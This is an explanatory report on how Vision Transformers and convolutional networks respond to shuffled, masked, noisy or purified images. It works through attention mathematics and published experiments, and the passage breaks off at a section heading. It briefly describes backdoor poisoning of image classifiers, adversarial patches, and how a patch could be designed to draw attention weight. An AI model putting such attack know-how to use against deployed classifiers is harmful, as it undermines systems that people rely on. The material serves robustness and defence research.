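# Vision Transformers and input preprocessing that disrupts correlations between image patches

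## How Vision Transformers and convolutional networks read an image

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is an image model that splits a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Its central operation, self-attention, compares every patch with every other and uses the comparisons to set how much information passes between them. Convolutional networks (CNNs), the older family, slide small filters with fixed weights over neighbouring pixels. Both can classify images by turning a photograph's pixel values into a label such as "church" or "dog".

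Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the Transformer for machine translation, where the input is a sequence of words or pieces of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as possible, at a time when CNNs dominated computer vision. ViTs are now used well beyond classification. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, describe ViTs trained without human labels as common foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

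Many systems alter an image before classifying it, for example by resizing it, compressing it or removing a possible attack. If a ViT depends on relations between patches, preprocessing that disturbs those relations might be particularly harmful to it. That depends first on how the model forms those relations.

### One image through a Vision Transformer

A ViT divides an image of height *H* and width *W* into square patches of side *P*, which gives *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches. For a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels and patches of 16×16 pixels, that is 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, in a grid of 14 rows and 14 columns. This report calls them model patches to distinguish them from the blocks into which an experimenter may cut the same image.

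Each model patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The model multiplies them by a learned matrix to produce a vector, the patch's token. In ViT-Base, the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, a token also has 768 entries. They took this size from the language model BERT, so it matches the patch size by coincidence. ViT-B/16 is ViT-Base with 16×16 patches.

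The token does not yet record where the patch was in the image, so the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector for one place in the grid. Before training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the model has to learn from its training images which places are neighbours. If a patch of sky moves from the top of the photograph to the bottom, its token receives the embedding for the bottom.

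The model adds one more token, the class token, to the front of the sequence. It starts as a learned vector rather than an image patch, and receives information from the other tokens as it passes through the network. In ViT-Base, the 197 tokens pass through 12 layers. Each layer first applies self-attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a small neural network that processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the existing token instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a classifier converts the class token into one score per class (1,000 for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs), and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

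### Self-attention

Within a layer, three learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only for comparison. The value is the information that one token can pass to another. To update token *i*, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token *j*, which gives a large number when the two vectors point in similar directions. It then converts these scores into attention weights and uses them to average the values:

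$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that number. The fraction is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes each token's weights sum to one. For example, if there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their exponentials would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising one token's score always lowers the weights of the others.

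ViT-Base runs this calculation 12 times in parallel in every layer. Each run, or "head", has its own matrices and works with vectors of length 64, and another matrix combines the heads' outputs. Each head produces a 197 × 197 table of weights for every image.

Researchers often treat this table as a map of the relations between patches. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective*, take the weight from patch *i* to patch *j* as the strength of the relation between them. *ViTGuard* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks, describes self-attention as establishing a global correlation between patches. "Correlation" is a loose term here, because statistical correlation is symmetric, whereas the weight from *i* to *j* can be large when the weight from *j* to *i* is almost zero, since queries and keys come from different matrices.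 Each token also combines the content of its patch with a position embedding, so a high weight may reflect similar content, a particular relative position, or both. An experiment that disrupts one of these relations may leave the other largely intact.

### The same image through a convolutional network

A CNN starts from the same grid of pixels but does not cut it into patches. Its first layer has a set of filters, each a small array of learned weights. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole image. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, and the next layer applies its filters to that. One filter may respond to vertical edges and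 another to a change of colour. Because a filter's weights are the same everywhere, an edge produces the same response on the left of the image as on the right.

The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the region of the original image that can affect it. After one layer of 3×3 filters it is 3 pixels wide, after two layers 5, and after three layers 7. At that rate a network would need 112 layers to span 224 pixels. Practical CNNs need fewer because they shrink the feature maps along the way. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, reduces the 224×224 image in stages to a 7×7 map, in which neighboring positions are 32 pixels apart in the original image. It then averages over the 49 positions and converts the average into class scores. The averaging itself does not preserve where in the map a feature appeared.

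### Where the designs differ

Training fixes both the learned matrices of a ViT and the filters of a CNN, but the two combine information from across an image in different ways. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that a convolution applies the same filter weights to every input, while self-attention depends on the input's content. A ViT computes new attention weights for each image, so changing the image changes the weights.

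The two architectures also differ in how far information can travel in one layer. In a ViT, a patch in the top left corner can pass information to one in the bottom right in the first layer, whereas a CNN needs a stack of layers to connect distant positions, as Vaswani and colleagues note. Not all attention heads in a ViT use this range. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues inspected trained ViTs, some heads in the lowest layers drew on most of the image, while others drew on patches close to the one they were updating.

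Neither difference determines whether a disturbed image harms a ViT or a CNN more. Damage to one patch can spread to every token of a ViT in a single layer, but the attention weights may also shift away from the damaged patch, and every token can still attend directly to the other 195. A CNN confines the damage to a neighbourhood at first, but its filters cannot give a damaged pixel less weight than an intact one. CNNs also depend on relations between parts of the image, in their case neighbouring pixels, and a cut through an object breaks those relations too.

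Differences in training data complicate any comparison between ViTs and CNNs. A CNN has the two-dimensional neighbourhood built into each layer, but a ViT must learn nearly all spatial relations from data, so developers often pre-train ViTs on larger datasets. The main ImageNet dataset has 1.3 million images, and its superset ImageNet-21k has 14 million. If a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k withstands a disturbance better than a CNN trained on the main dataset, the cause may be the extra data rather than self-attention.

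### Attacks, defences and how researchers score them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a model misclassify it or make some other mistake. For example, an attacker might change each pixel of a cat photograph by at most 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255 and cause the model to label it "dog". An adversarial patch concentrates the change in one small region, where the attacker can set the pixels freely. The usual example is a printed sticker on a road sign. An adversarial patch need not match a model patch in size or position. Ordinary noise or blur, which nobody designed to mislead the model, is called natural corruption.

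To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training process. The attacker adds a trigger to some training images and relabels them, and the trained model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, give the example of a compromised model that labels a photograph of a church "dog" when the photograph carries the trigger. In their experiments, the attacker poisons 5% of the training images. One trigger is a 9×9-pixel pattern on 256×256 images; others are a faint picture blended over the whole image and a slight geometric warp.

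Purification means processing an input before it reaches the model to remove any attack it may carry. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) lists simple operations such as halving an image's size and enlarging it again, blurring and resharpening it, JPEG compression, and rotating it by 15° and back. Diffusion purification adds noise to the image, then removes it with a generative diffusion model. The defender usually does not know which inputs carry an attack and so processes all of them. Yu and colleagues warn that both blurring and restoration by a diffusion model can alter what an image shows.

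For this reason studies report several numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model labels correctly, and a defence's clean accuracy drop is the number of percentage points by which it lowers that share. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on attacked images, which papers on backdoors often call poisoned accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the model does what the attacker wants. In *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a purifier lowered the clean accuracy of a backdoored ViT from 95.85% to 93.85%, a drop of 2 points. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.73%, and robust accuracy after purification was 91.41%. A low attack success rate does not guarantee high robust accuracy, because a crude purifier can destroy so much of the image along with the trigger that the model returns a different wrong label.

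### The claim

The claim examined here is that preprocessing that breaks the relations between patches, including purification, lowers a ViT's accuracy more than a CNN's because the ViT uses those relations to classify images. A plausible argument for this claim is that preprocessing changes the tokens, which changes the attention weights, so the class token gathers the wrong information.

Published arguments tend to support parts of this chain. *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch* (2023) raises the suspicion that weakness against noise, blur and adversarial perturbations is inherent to self-attention, because it relies on patches and may become too sensitive to changes in them. This suspicion does not rest on a comparison with CNNs. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) criticise existing purifiers for neglecting the relations between patches.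 But they argue that attacks distort these relations and that a purifier should preserve them, so in their account good purification could help a model that depends on them. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) does compare the two families, and reports that the clean accuracy of ViTs is more sensitive than that of CNNs to rearranging patches but less sensitive to removing them.

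Testing the claim requires showing that the same preprocessing reduces a ViT's accuracy more than a CNN's. Even then, the cause would remain uncertain, because the preprocessing might have reduced the ViT's accuracy mainly by making individual patches unreadable rather than by disrupting the relations between them.

### What preprocessing can disturb

Preprocessing can change where the patches lie. If an experimenter cuts the 224×224 photograph into shuffle blocks of 16×16 pixels, aligned with the model's grid, and rearranges them, each model patch keeps its pixels but gets the position embedding of its new location. Similarities in content between patches remain, but their original relative positions are lost. Larger blocks preserve more of the original layout. A shuffle block of 112×112 pixels contains 49 model patches, which stay in the same arrangement within the block.

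Preprocessing can also change what each patch contains. Noise, blur, compression and blacked-out regions leave every patch in its place but alter its pixels. *Semantic-Syntactic Discrepancy in Images (SSDI)* (2024) makes a similar distinction between changing the natural arrangement of an object's features and erasing the features themselves. For shuffling, the distinction depends on block size. Shuffling blocks of 8×8 pixels nominally only moves parts of the image, but it changes the content of every token because each model patch receives four fragments from different parts of the photograph.

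Finally, preprocessing can change how the content lines up with the model's patch grid. If the whole photograph shifts 8 pixels right and 8 down, it looks the same to a person, but each model patch away from the border now combines quarters of four former patches. A shift of 16 pixels moves the contents of whole patches into neighbouring ones. Cropping, rotation, and shrinking with a padded border all disturb the alignment, and they usually change position or content too. A CNN has no such patch grid, and its filter responses move approximately with the image. The match is inexact because some stages shrink the feature maps.

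Purifiers differ in whether they change the content of patches or their positions. A blur or a diffusion model changes the patches' content, and possibly their similarity to one another, but leaves them in place. Shuffling along the grid moves the patches without changing their content. A ViT that fails on shuffled images may therefore still work well on images purified by blurring or diffusion.

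## How a change in the patches changes attention

Preprocessing changes pixels, and a ViT multiplies the pixels of each model patch by a fixed matrix to produce a token. This step is equivalent to a convolution whose filters are 16 pixels wide and move 16 pixels at a time. A ViT and a CNN respond to a disturbance in the same way at first, because both multiply changed pixels by unchanged weights. They diverge when the ViT computes its attention weights from the changed tokens.

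### From changed tokens to changed weights

Let $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ be the score between tokens *i* and *j* before the softmax. If preprocessing changes both patches, the query becomes $q_i + \Delta q_i$ and the key becomes $k_j + \Delta k_j$. Multiplying out the new product and subtracting the old one gives the change in the score:

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{\Delta q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

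If only patch *j* changes, only the middle term remains. Even a large change in the key may then barely affect the score, because only the part of the change that lies along the query affects the dot product. In the 64 dimensions of a ViT-Base head, a random vector typically has about one eighth of its length along any given direction. Random noise in the keys therefore tends to disturb the scores less than an adversarial change of the same size, which an attacker can aim along the queries.

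The softmax then converts scores into weights. Its derivative shows how the weight on token *j* responds to a small change in the score of token *l*:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ij}}{\partial s_{il}} = \alpha_{ij}(\delta_{jl} - \alpha_{il})$$

Here $\delta_{jl}$ is 1 if *j* and *l* are the same token and 0 otherwise. Raising a token's score increases its weight α at the rate α(1 − α) and reduces the other tokens' weights in proportion to their current values. The rate peaks at 0.25, when α is 0.5, and approaches zero as α approaches 0 or 1.

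Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If preprocessing lowers the first score to 2.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the weights become 0.592, 0.359 and 0.049. The second token's weight triples although neither its patch nor its score has changed. The derivative is accurate only for small changes. Here it gives a fall of 0.17 in the first weight, but the actual fall is 0.27, because the rate increases as the weight approaches one half.

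The effect of lowering a score by 1.5 depends heavily on how the weight was spread beforehand:

| Scores before the change | Affected token's weight before | Weight after | Weight moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 equal scores | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Two equal scores | 0.500 | 0.182 | 0.318 |
| 4, 2 and 0 (highest falls) | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.275 |
| 10, 2 and 0 (highest falls) | 0.9996 | 0.998 | 0.001 |

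*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the attention weights never move more than half as far as the scores, whatever the number of tokens. In the three-token example, the scores move a straight-line distance of 1.5 and the weights move 0.37, below the limit of 0.75. Nair also perturbed the attention scores of three sizes of ViT on photographs from two datasets, and the ratio of weight change to score change stayed below one half in every head and layer. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) shows how this sensitivity depends on the weights. It is close to the limit when two tokens share nearly all the weight, zero when one token has all of it, and 1/*N* when *N* tokens share it equally.

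This limit covers the softmax but not the scores that enter it. According to *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), the sensitivity of dot-product self-attention as a whole has no upper limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, and its output can change faster when the tokens are more spread out. Real ViTs are less extreme because they normalise every token before attention. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out that this keeps the inputs within a bounded region.

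Yudin and colleagues also tested whether the sensitivity of attention affects accuracy. They trained a ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with and without a penalty that pushes attention towards either very concentrated or very even distributions. They then attacked both versions with PGD, which refines a perturbation over several steps, and limited changes in brightness to 2 levels out of 255. The penalty raised accuracy under this attack from 27.47% to 32.58% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.05% to 88.83%. Under the stronger AutoAttack, accuracy rose only from 2.10% to 3.62%. Sensitive attention therefore seems to contribute to the model's weakness, but the penalty left most of that weakness in place.

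The softmax partly cancels some disturbances because it depends only on differences between scores. Lowering all three scores in the example by 1.5 would leave the weights unchanged, and so would adding the same vector to every key. Brightening every pixel equally comes close to this second case, since it adds the same vector to every patch's token before normalisation. The cancellation is incomplete because the queries change too, and a changed query can raise the score for one key while lowering it for another.

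### From changed weights to a changed prediction

The updated token is the weighted average $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, so a disturbance can reach it through the values or through the weights. For small changes the two effects add up:

$$\Delta o_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta s_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)$$

*How Smooth Is Attention?* gives an equivalent formula that separates the second sum into the effects of changed queries and changed keys. The factor $(v_j - o_i)$ means that moving weight between tokens with similar values barely changes the output. In the three-token example, suppose one entry of the value vector is 1.0 for the first token, 0.9 for the second and 0 for the third, perhaps because the first two patches show the same dog. The shift in weights then lowers that output entry only from 0.97 to 0.92. If the second patch showed grass and had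 a value of 0, the same shift would lower the output entry from 0.87 to 0.59.

The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the updated tokens, so the disturbance carries forward. In the first layer, the class token's query is the same for every image, so preprocessing can change the class token's attention output only through the patches' keys and values. From the second layer on, the disturbance also affects this query.

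Measurements show that corrupting an image changes attention. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) gives an example of Gaussian noise completely changing which tokens receive the most attention. *SATA* (2024) compares the class token's attention on clean and corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs, using a ViT modified for robustness. The similarity dropped sharply in the later layers. The paper also measured spatial autocorrelation, or how closely a token resembles its neighbours. The scores for clean and corrupted images stayed similar throughout, averaging above 0.8. Corruption can therefore change the attention weights considerably while preserving much of the similarity between neighbouring patches. Neither comparison shows how much of the lost accuracy comes from the changed weights, because corruption also damages the values.

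### Reordering intact patches

If preprocessing moves patches without changing their pixels, the effect on attention depends on how the model encodes position.

Without position embeddings, self-attention is permutation-equivariant: reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) states this property for image patches, and *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) gives a short proof. Put the tokens in the rows of a matrix *X*, and let Π be a matrix that reorders rows. Since the model computes queries, keys and values separately for each token, reordering the tokens turns *Q*, *K* and *V* into Π*Q*, Π*K* and Π*V*. The rest follows in one line:

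$$\mathrm{Attn}(\Pi X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\Pi Q K^{\top} \Pi^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\Pi V = \Pi\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\Pi^{\top}\Pi V = \Pi\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$$

Reordering the rows and columns of the score table only reorders the output of the softmax, which works on each row separately, and Π⊤Π cancels because Π⊤ undoes the reordering by Π. The other parts of a layer process each token by itself, so the property holds for the whole stack. The class token stays at the front while the patches move. Its weights move with the patches, so its weighted average and the prediction stay the same. A ViT of this kind would give a scrambled photograph the same label as the original, provided that every model patch is kept intact.

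The property holds for every rearrangement of the patches only if each patch can attend to all the others. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) notes that when patches attend only to their neighbours, the property holds only for rearrangements that preserve those neighbourhoods.

### What position embeddings add

A standard ViT adds a position embedding $p_i$ to the content $x_i$ of each patch. Leaving normalisation aside, and writing *M* for the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix, the score in the first layer splits into four parts:

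$$\sqrt{d}\,s_{ij} = x_i M x_j^{\top} + x_i M p_j^{\top} + p_i M x_j^{\top} + p_i M p_j^{\top}$$

The term $x_i M x_j^{\top}$ compares the content of two patches and stays the same wherever they are moved. The term $p_i M p_j^{\top}$ depends only on two positions in the grid. If a head has learned to attend to the patch on the left, it will still do so after shuffling, but it will take in the content of an unrelated patch. The two terms that combine content and position also change, because each patch's content is now paired with a different position embedding.

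Preprocessing must disrupt the patches before the model adds position embeddings. As *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) explains, a Transformer gets position from these embeddings rather than from the order of its input. Reordering the tokens after the embeddings are added leaves each patch with its original embedding, so the class token's output doesn't change. Shuffling the image itself gives every moved patch the wrong position embedding.

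In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) gave patches false positions without altering the image and measured the loss of accuracy. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a token as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. After the second layer of a ViT-Base, about 20 of the 3,840 features encoded position, most of them marking a band of one or two rows or columns. The researchers swapped these features between patches of the same image. As a control, they took the features from the same place in a different image, which leaves the encoded position correct. The control lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. In three differently trained models, false positions lowered it by 24.8, 24.2 and 31.4 points more than the control did.

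Deleting the features did less damage, though the drop was still 13.9 to 18.7 points larger than the drop from deleting equally active features unrelated to position. This suggests that false position information harms a trained model more than missing position information. The result also fits an observation in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) that ViTs keep much of their accuracy when researchers degrade or remove position information, presumably because the content of the patches reveals part of the layout.

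Many newer ViTs encode position differently. *Active Spatial Guidance* (2026) lists several methods that change the attention scores instead of adding a vector to the token, such as a learned bonus for each relative position or a penalty that grows with distance. Rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the patch's row and column, so the score reflects the offset between two patches. According to *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision*, relative encodings, unlike absolute embeddings, let a model's response shift with the image. Shifting a photograph by exactly one model patch should therefore disturb a model with relative encodings less than one with absolute embeddings, except at the border.

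Rotary models also apply position in every layer. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in only the first six layers of four models, the later layers rebuilt 50–71% of the lost spatial structure, measured by whether nearby patches had more similar tokens. This recovery would not help with a shuffled image, because every layer would receive the same false positions.

### The same disturbances in a convolutional network

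For a filter with weights *w*(*u*), the response at pixel *p* is a weighted sum of the pixels around it, and so is the change in the response:

$$y(p) = \sum_u w(u)\,x(p+u), \qquad \Delta y(p) = \sum_u w(u)\,\Delta x(p+u)$$

A filter's weights stay fixed, so its response stays the same when the pixels beneath it are unchanged. In the earlier example, by contrast, the second token's influence tripled because another token had changed.

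Shuffling can create false edges at the borders between shuffle blocks. A 3×3 filter whose three rows are each (−1, 0, 1) detects vertical edges, and its response to a uniform patch of sky is zero. If shuffling places sky of brightness 0.8 beside soil of brightness 0.2, the response at the border has a size of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The network then detects a strong edge that belongs to no object, and later layers may combine it with real edges into a false shape.

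The share of positions affected by the shuffle grows with depth. In a shuffle block of 16×16 pixels, a 3×3 filter crosses the border at 60 of the 256 positions, or 23%. After three such layers, the receptive field is 7 pixels wide and crosses the border at 61% of positions. Once it is wider than 16 pixels, it crosses a border everywhere. With 112×112 blocks, the share after three layers is only about 10%. Some features survive because a texture or an object part that fits within a block produces the same responses in its new place, and the averaging at the end of ResNet-50 discards their positions.

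A ViT whose patch grid matches the shuffle blocks avoids the false edges, since no token contains a border between blocks, but it still receives the patches in the wrong positions. Shuffling therefore affects the two kinds of network differently, so comparing their accuracy alone cannot isolate the effect of disrupting the relations between patches.

### What limits the damage

Averaging reduces random error. If independent noise of equal size affects every token's value, the error in the weighted average is the error in a single value multiplied by $\sqrt{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2}$. This factor is about 0.07 with 197 equal weights, but 0.88 with weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Concentrated attention weights are hard to change, but they pass on almost all of the damage to the patch with the largest weight. Averaging does not help against changes that shift all tokens in the same direction,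 such as a loss of fine detail across the whole image.

Each layer adds its output to the existing tokens through residual connections, so information can bypass a layer. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues could delete any single layer except the first from trained ViTs without greatly reducing ImageNet accuracy, as other researchers had found for ResNets. Deleting several self-attention steps hurt accuracy more than deleting the same number of the small networks that process tokens separately. These results make it plausible that a ViT can survive badly disrupted attention in one layer, but a disturbed image is a harder case because it affects the attention weights in every layer.

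Redundancy provides further protection, because an object usually covers several patches. A ViT that loses one patch of a dog's back can draw on the next one. *AtMan* (2023), a method for explaining the predictions of Transformers, accounts for this redundancy. Suppressing one token may reveal little about its importance when similar tokens carry the same information, so AtMan finds tokens with similar vectors and suppresses them together.

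### How far ViTs use similarity and position

How much harm a disruption does depends on how much a trained ViT relies on each kind of patch correlation. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates content from position in two trained models, a ViT-B/16 trained with labels and a DINOv2 model trained without them. It averages the tokens at each position over 5,000 ImageNet photographs to get the positional part, and treats whatever is specific to an image as content. In both models, comparisons of content with content accounted for the largest share of the query–key scores, followed by combinations of content and position. Individual heads specialised, some of them mainly in position.

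The labelled model represented position clearly in its early layers, but by the fifth layer the two-dimensional grid had collapsed into something closer to a line. False positions should therefore do most of their direct damage early in such a model. But a small share of the score can still matter for accuracy, since accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points in the swapping experiment.

Wu and colleagues studied which patches attend to each other in a ViT-L/16 with 24 layers. They used SIFT, an older image-processing algorithm, to count the keypoints in each patch, which are distinctive points such as corners. They then identified the patches that received clearly more attention than average and calculated what proportion contained keypoints, counting patches with many keypoints more heavily. In the early layers, attention was broad and depended little on whether the patch being updated contained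 keypoints. In the middle layers, attention narrowed, and patches with keypoints increasingly attended to other patches with keypoints, far more than patches without them did. Attention broadened slightly again in the last layers.

Wu and colleagues masked patches in a ViT-B/16 according to how strongly each attended to keypoint patches. Masking the 40% with the lowest scores barely changed ImageNet accuracy, from 81.34% to 81.06%, and masking the lowest 5% raised it to 82.73%. Masking the highest-scoring patches reduced accuracy slowly at first, then steeply once the share passed somewhere between 10% and 20%. These results establish a preference for detailed regions, but not the relation between patches of similar meaning that Wu and colleagues infer, because a keypoint on a dog's eye counts the same as one on a fence. Masking detailed regions also removes the object itself, so the steep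 loss might not come from broken relations.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues left the image unchanged and blocked attention in trained ViTs between patches more than a certain distance apart. The class token could still exchange information with every patch. Accuracy declined gradually as they reduced the permitted distance, although the models had trained with unrestricted attention. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen pairs reduced accuracy considerably more in most cases, except in a large ViT trained only on the main ImageNet dataset. Random blocking cuts many links between neighbouring patches and keeps many distant ones, so the result suggests that these models depend more on nearby patches than on distant ones.

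The researchers also blocked all attention between patches in some layers of a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on 300 million images. This had relatively little effect in the last layers but caused a large loss in performance in the first layers. They also found that the patch tokens change little in the later layers, which mostly gather information into the class token, and this may explain the difference. Relations between patches therefore matter a great deal to a ViT, but mainly in the early layers and between neighbours. The test did not include a CNN, so it does not show whether disturbing an image harms a ViT more than a CNN.

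### What the mechanism predicts

If shuffling moves intact patches to new positions on the model's grid, the accuracy a ViT loses should depend on how much it relies on position. A ViT without position encoding should lose none, and the loss should be smaller when the shuffled blocks are larger. A CNN should also lose more accuracy as the blocks shrink, because more of its filters cross the false edges between blocks. The derivation does not determine whether the ViT or the CNN loses more.

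Shuffling blocks smaller than a model patch should hurt a ViT much more, because it puts false edges inside the tokens and also changes the content comparisons. If this reasoning is right, the block size at which accuracy collapses should depend on the patch size, and a ViT with 32×32 patches should fail at larger shuffle blocks than one with 16×16 patches.

Shifts and rotations that break the alignment with the grid should likewise reduce accuracy more in models with large patches. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this by applying 2,511 combinations of shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30° to each image, and counted the model as wrong on an image if any combination produced an error. ViTs with 16×16 patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets, but ViTs with 32×32 patches lost much more accuracy.

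Removing patches should reduce a ViT's accuracy only slightly while similar patches remain, but much more once the distinctive parts of the object are gone. The effect also depends on the key of whatever replaces the removed patches. A blank patch whose key matches few queries receives little attention weight, so more goes to the intact patches, whereas a CNN's filters respond to the edges of the blank region. An attacker can exploit the same mechanism by designing a patch whose key matches many queries, which draws weight away from the rest of the image. Having many similar patches then offers less protection, because the intact patches lose influence.

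Noise or other corruption across the whole image changes all attention scores at once. Any change common to all keys cancels in the softmax, and some of the random change averages out, but the remainder can build up from layer to layer. Losses should be larger where attention is divided between a few patches with similar scores, because small changes in score shift the most weight there.

Blurring, compression and diffusion purification leave each patch in its original position. They should harm attention if they erase the details that distinguish one patch's key from another's, which would bring the scores closer together and spread the weights more evenly. A CNN's filters would lose the same details, so this mechanism alone gives no reason to expect more harm to a ViT. If a purifier brings an attacked image's tokens closer to their original values, it should do the same for the attention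 weights.

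## Shuffling and removing patches at test time

Researchers test how much a trained network depends on the layout of an image by shuffling or blacking out parts of photographs and counting how many it still classifies correctly. If ViTs depend more than CNNs on relations between patches, they should lose more accuracy in these tests, but the best-known comparison found that they lost less.

### The comparison of 2021

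Naseer and colleagues tested three families of ViT on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Many of their results concern DeiT, which has almost the same design as the original ViT but was trained only on the main ImageNet dataset, with heavy data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). They compared DeiT-S (22 million parameters) with ResNet50, a CNN of about the same size.

In one test, they blacked out randomly chosen model patches. With half of the 196 patches black, DeiT-S classified 70% of the photographs correctly, while ResNet50 classified 0.1% correctly, the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with only a tenth of the image visible. The ViTs also remained more accurate when they removed mainly the object or mainly the background.

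Black squares that match the model patches might favour a ViT, so Naseer and colleagues also shifted the squares off the grid, changed their size, and in one version blacked out single pixels. The ViTs were still more accurate than the CNNs, although the largest, ViT-L, lost noticeably more accuracy with shifted squares. The ViTs' lead over ResNet50 narrowed considerably when the squares were 56 pixels wide, perhaps because squares that large often hide the whole object. RegNetY, a newer family of CNNs, did somewhat better than ResNet50 but still much worse than even the smallest DeiT.

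The attention maps suggest how the ViTs handled the missing patches. In the later layers of DeiT-B, attention fell mainly on the uncovered regions, as expected if the keys of blank patches match few queries. The final class token also changed fairly little. With half the patches black, its correlation with the class token of the intact photograph averaged 0.77, while the same correlation for ResNet50's final features averaged 0.13.

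Another result casts doubt on using black patches to test the effect of breaking relations between patches. Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 frame. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet50 only 5.4%. Each photograph was complete and unshuffled, so ResNet50 must have failed because of the smaller scale or the black surroundings.

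In the shuffling test, the researchers cut each photograph into a grid of equal blocks and rearranged the blocks at random. The DeiT models again kept more of their accuracy than ResNet50. A version without position embeddings kept even more, and Naseer and colleagues concluded that position embeddings are not crucial for correct classification.

The exception was DeiT models trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset with the local textures replaced so that a network has to learn shapes. Shuffling reduced their accuracy at least as much as it did for a ResNet50 trained on the same images, though they kept their advantage on black patches. Shuffling breaks up outlines, so it does more harm to a model that relies on them. But these DeiT models were also trained without data augmentation, because it made training unstable, and its absence may explain part of the result.

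### When the shuffle matches the model's grid

In the ViTs that Naseer and colleagues tested, accuracy rose to a peak when the number of shuffled blocks reached 196, the number of model patches. The peak has a geometric cause, and it is unexpected because a finer shuffle destroys more of the layout, which should make accuracy fall steadily as the blocks shrink.

Suppose an experimenter cuts the 224-pixel image into an 8×8 grid of shuffle blocks, each 28 pixels wide. The cuts fall at 28, 56, 84, 112, 140, 168 and 196 pixels, while the edges of the model patches fall at multiples of 16, so only the cut at 112 coincides with a patch edge. The other six each run through a column of model patches, which leaves eight of the 14 columns uncut. The same holds for the rows, so 8 × 8 = 64 model patches each lie within a single block. The remaining 132 mix content from separate parts of the photograph,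 96 of them from two blocks and 36 from four. Even the 64 rarely match a patch of the original photograph, because moving a block by 28 pixels changes its alignment with the 16-pixel grid.

With a 14×14 grid, the blocks are 16 pixels wide and every cut falls on the edge of a model patch. All 196 patches stay intact, so all the accuracy a ViT loses on these images must come from the patches being in the wrong positions.

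Naseer and colleagues also trained versions of DeiT-T with different patch sizes. Smaller patches made the model less accurate on normal photographs and more sensitive to the choice of shuffle grid. They give the model more positions to get wrong, although they also fit more easily inside a shuffle block, which should have helped.

### ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 by block size

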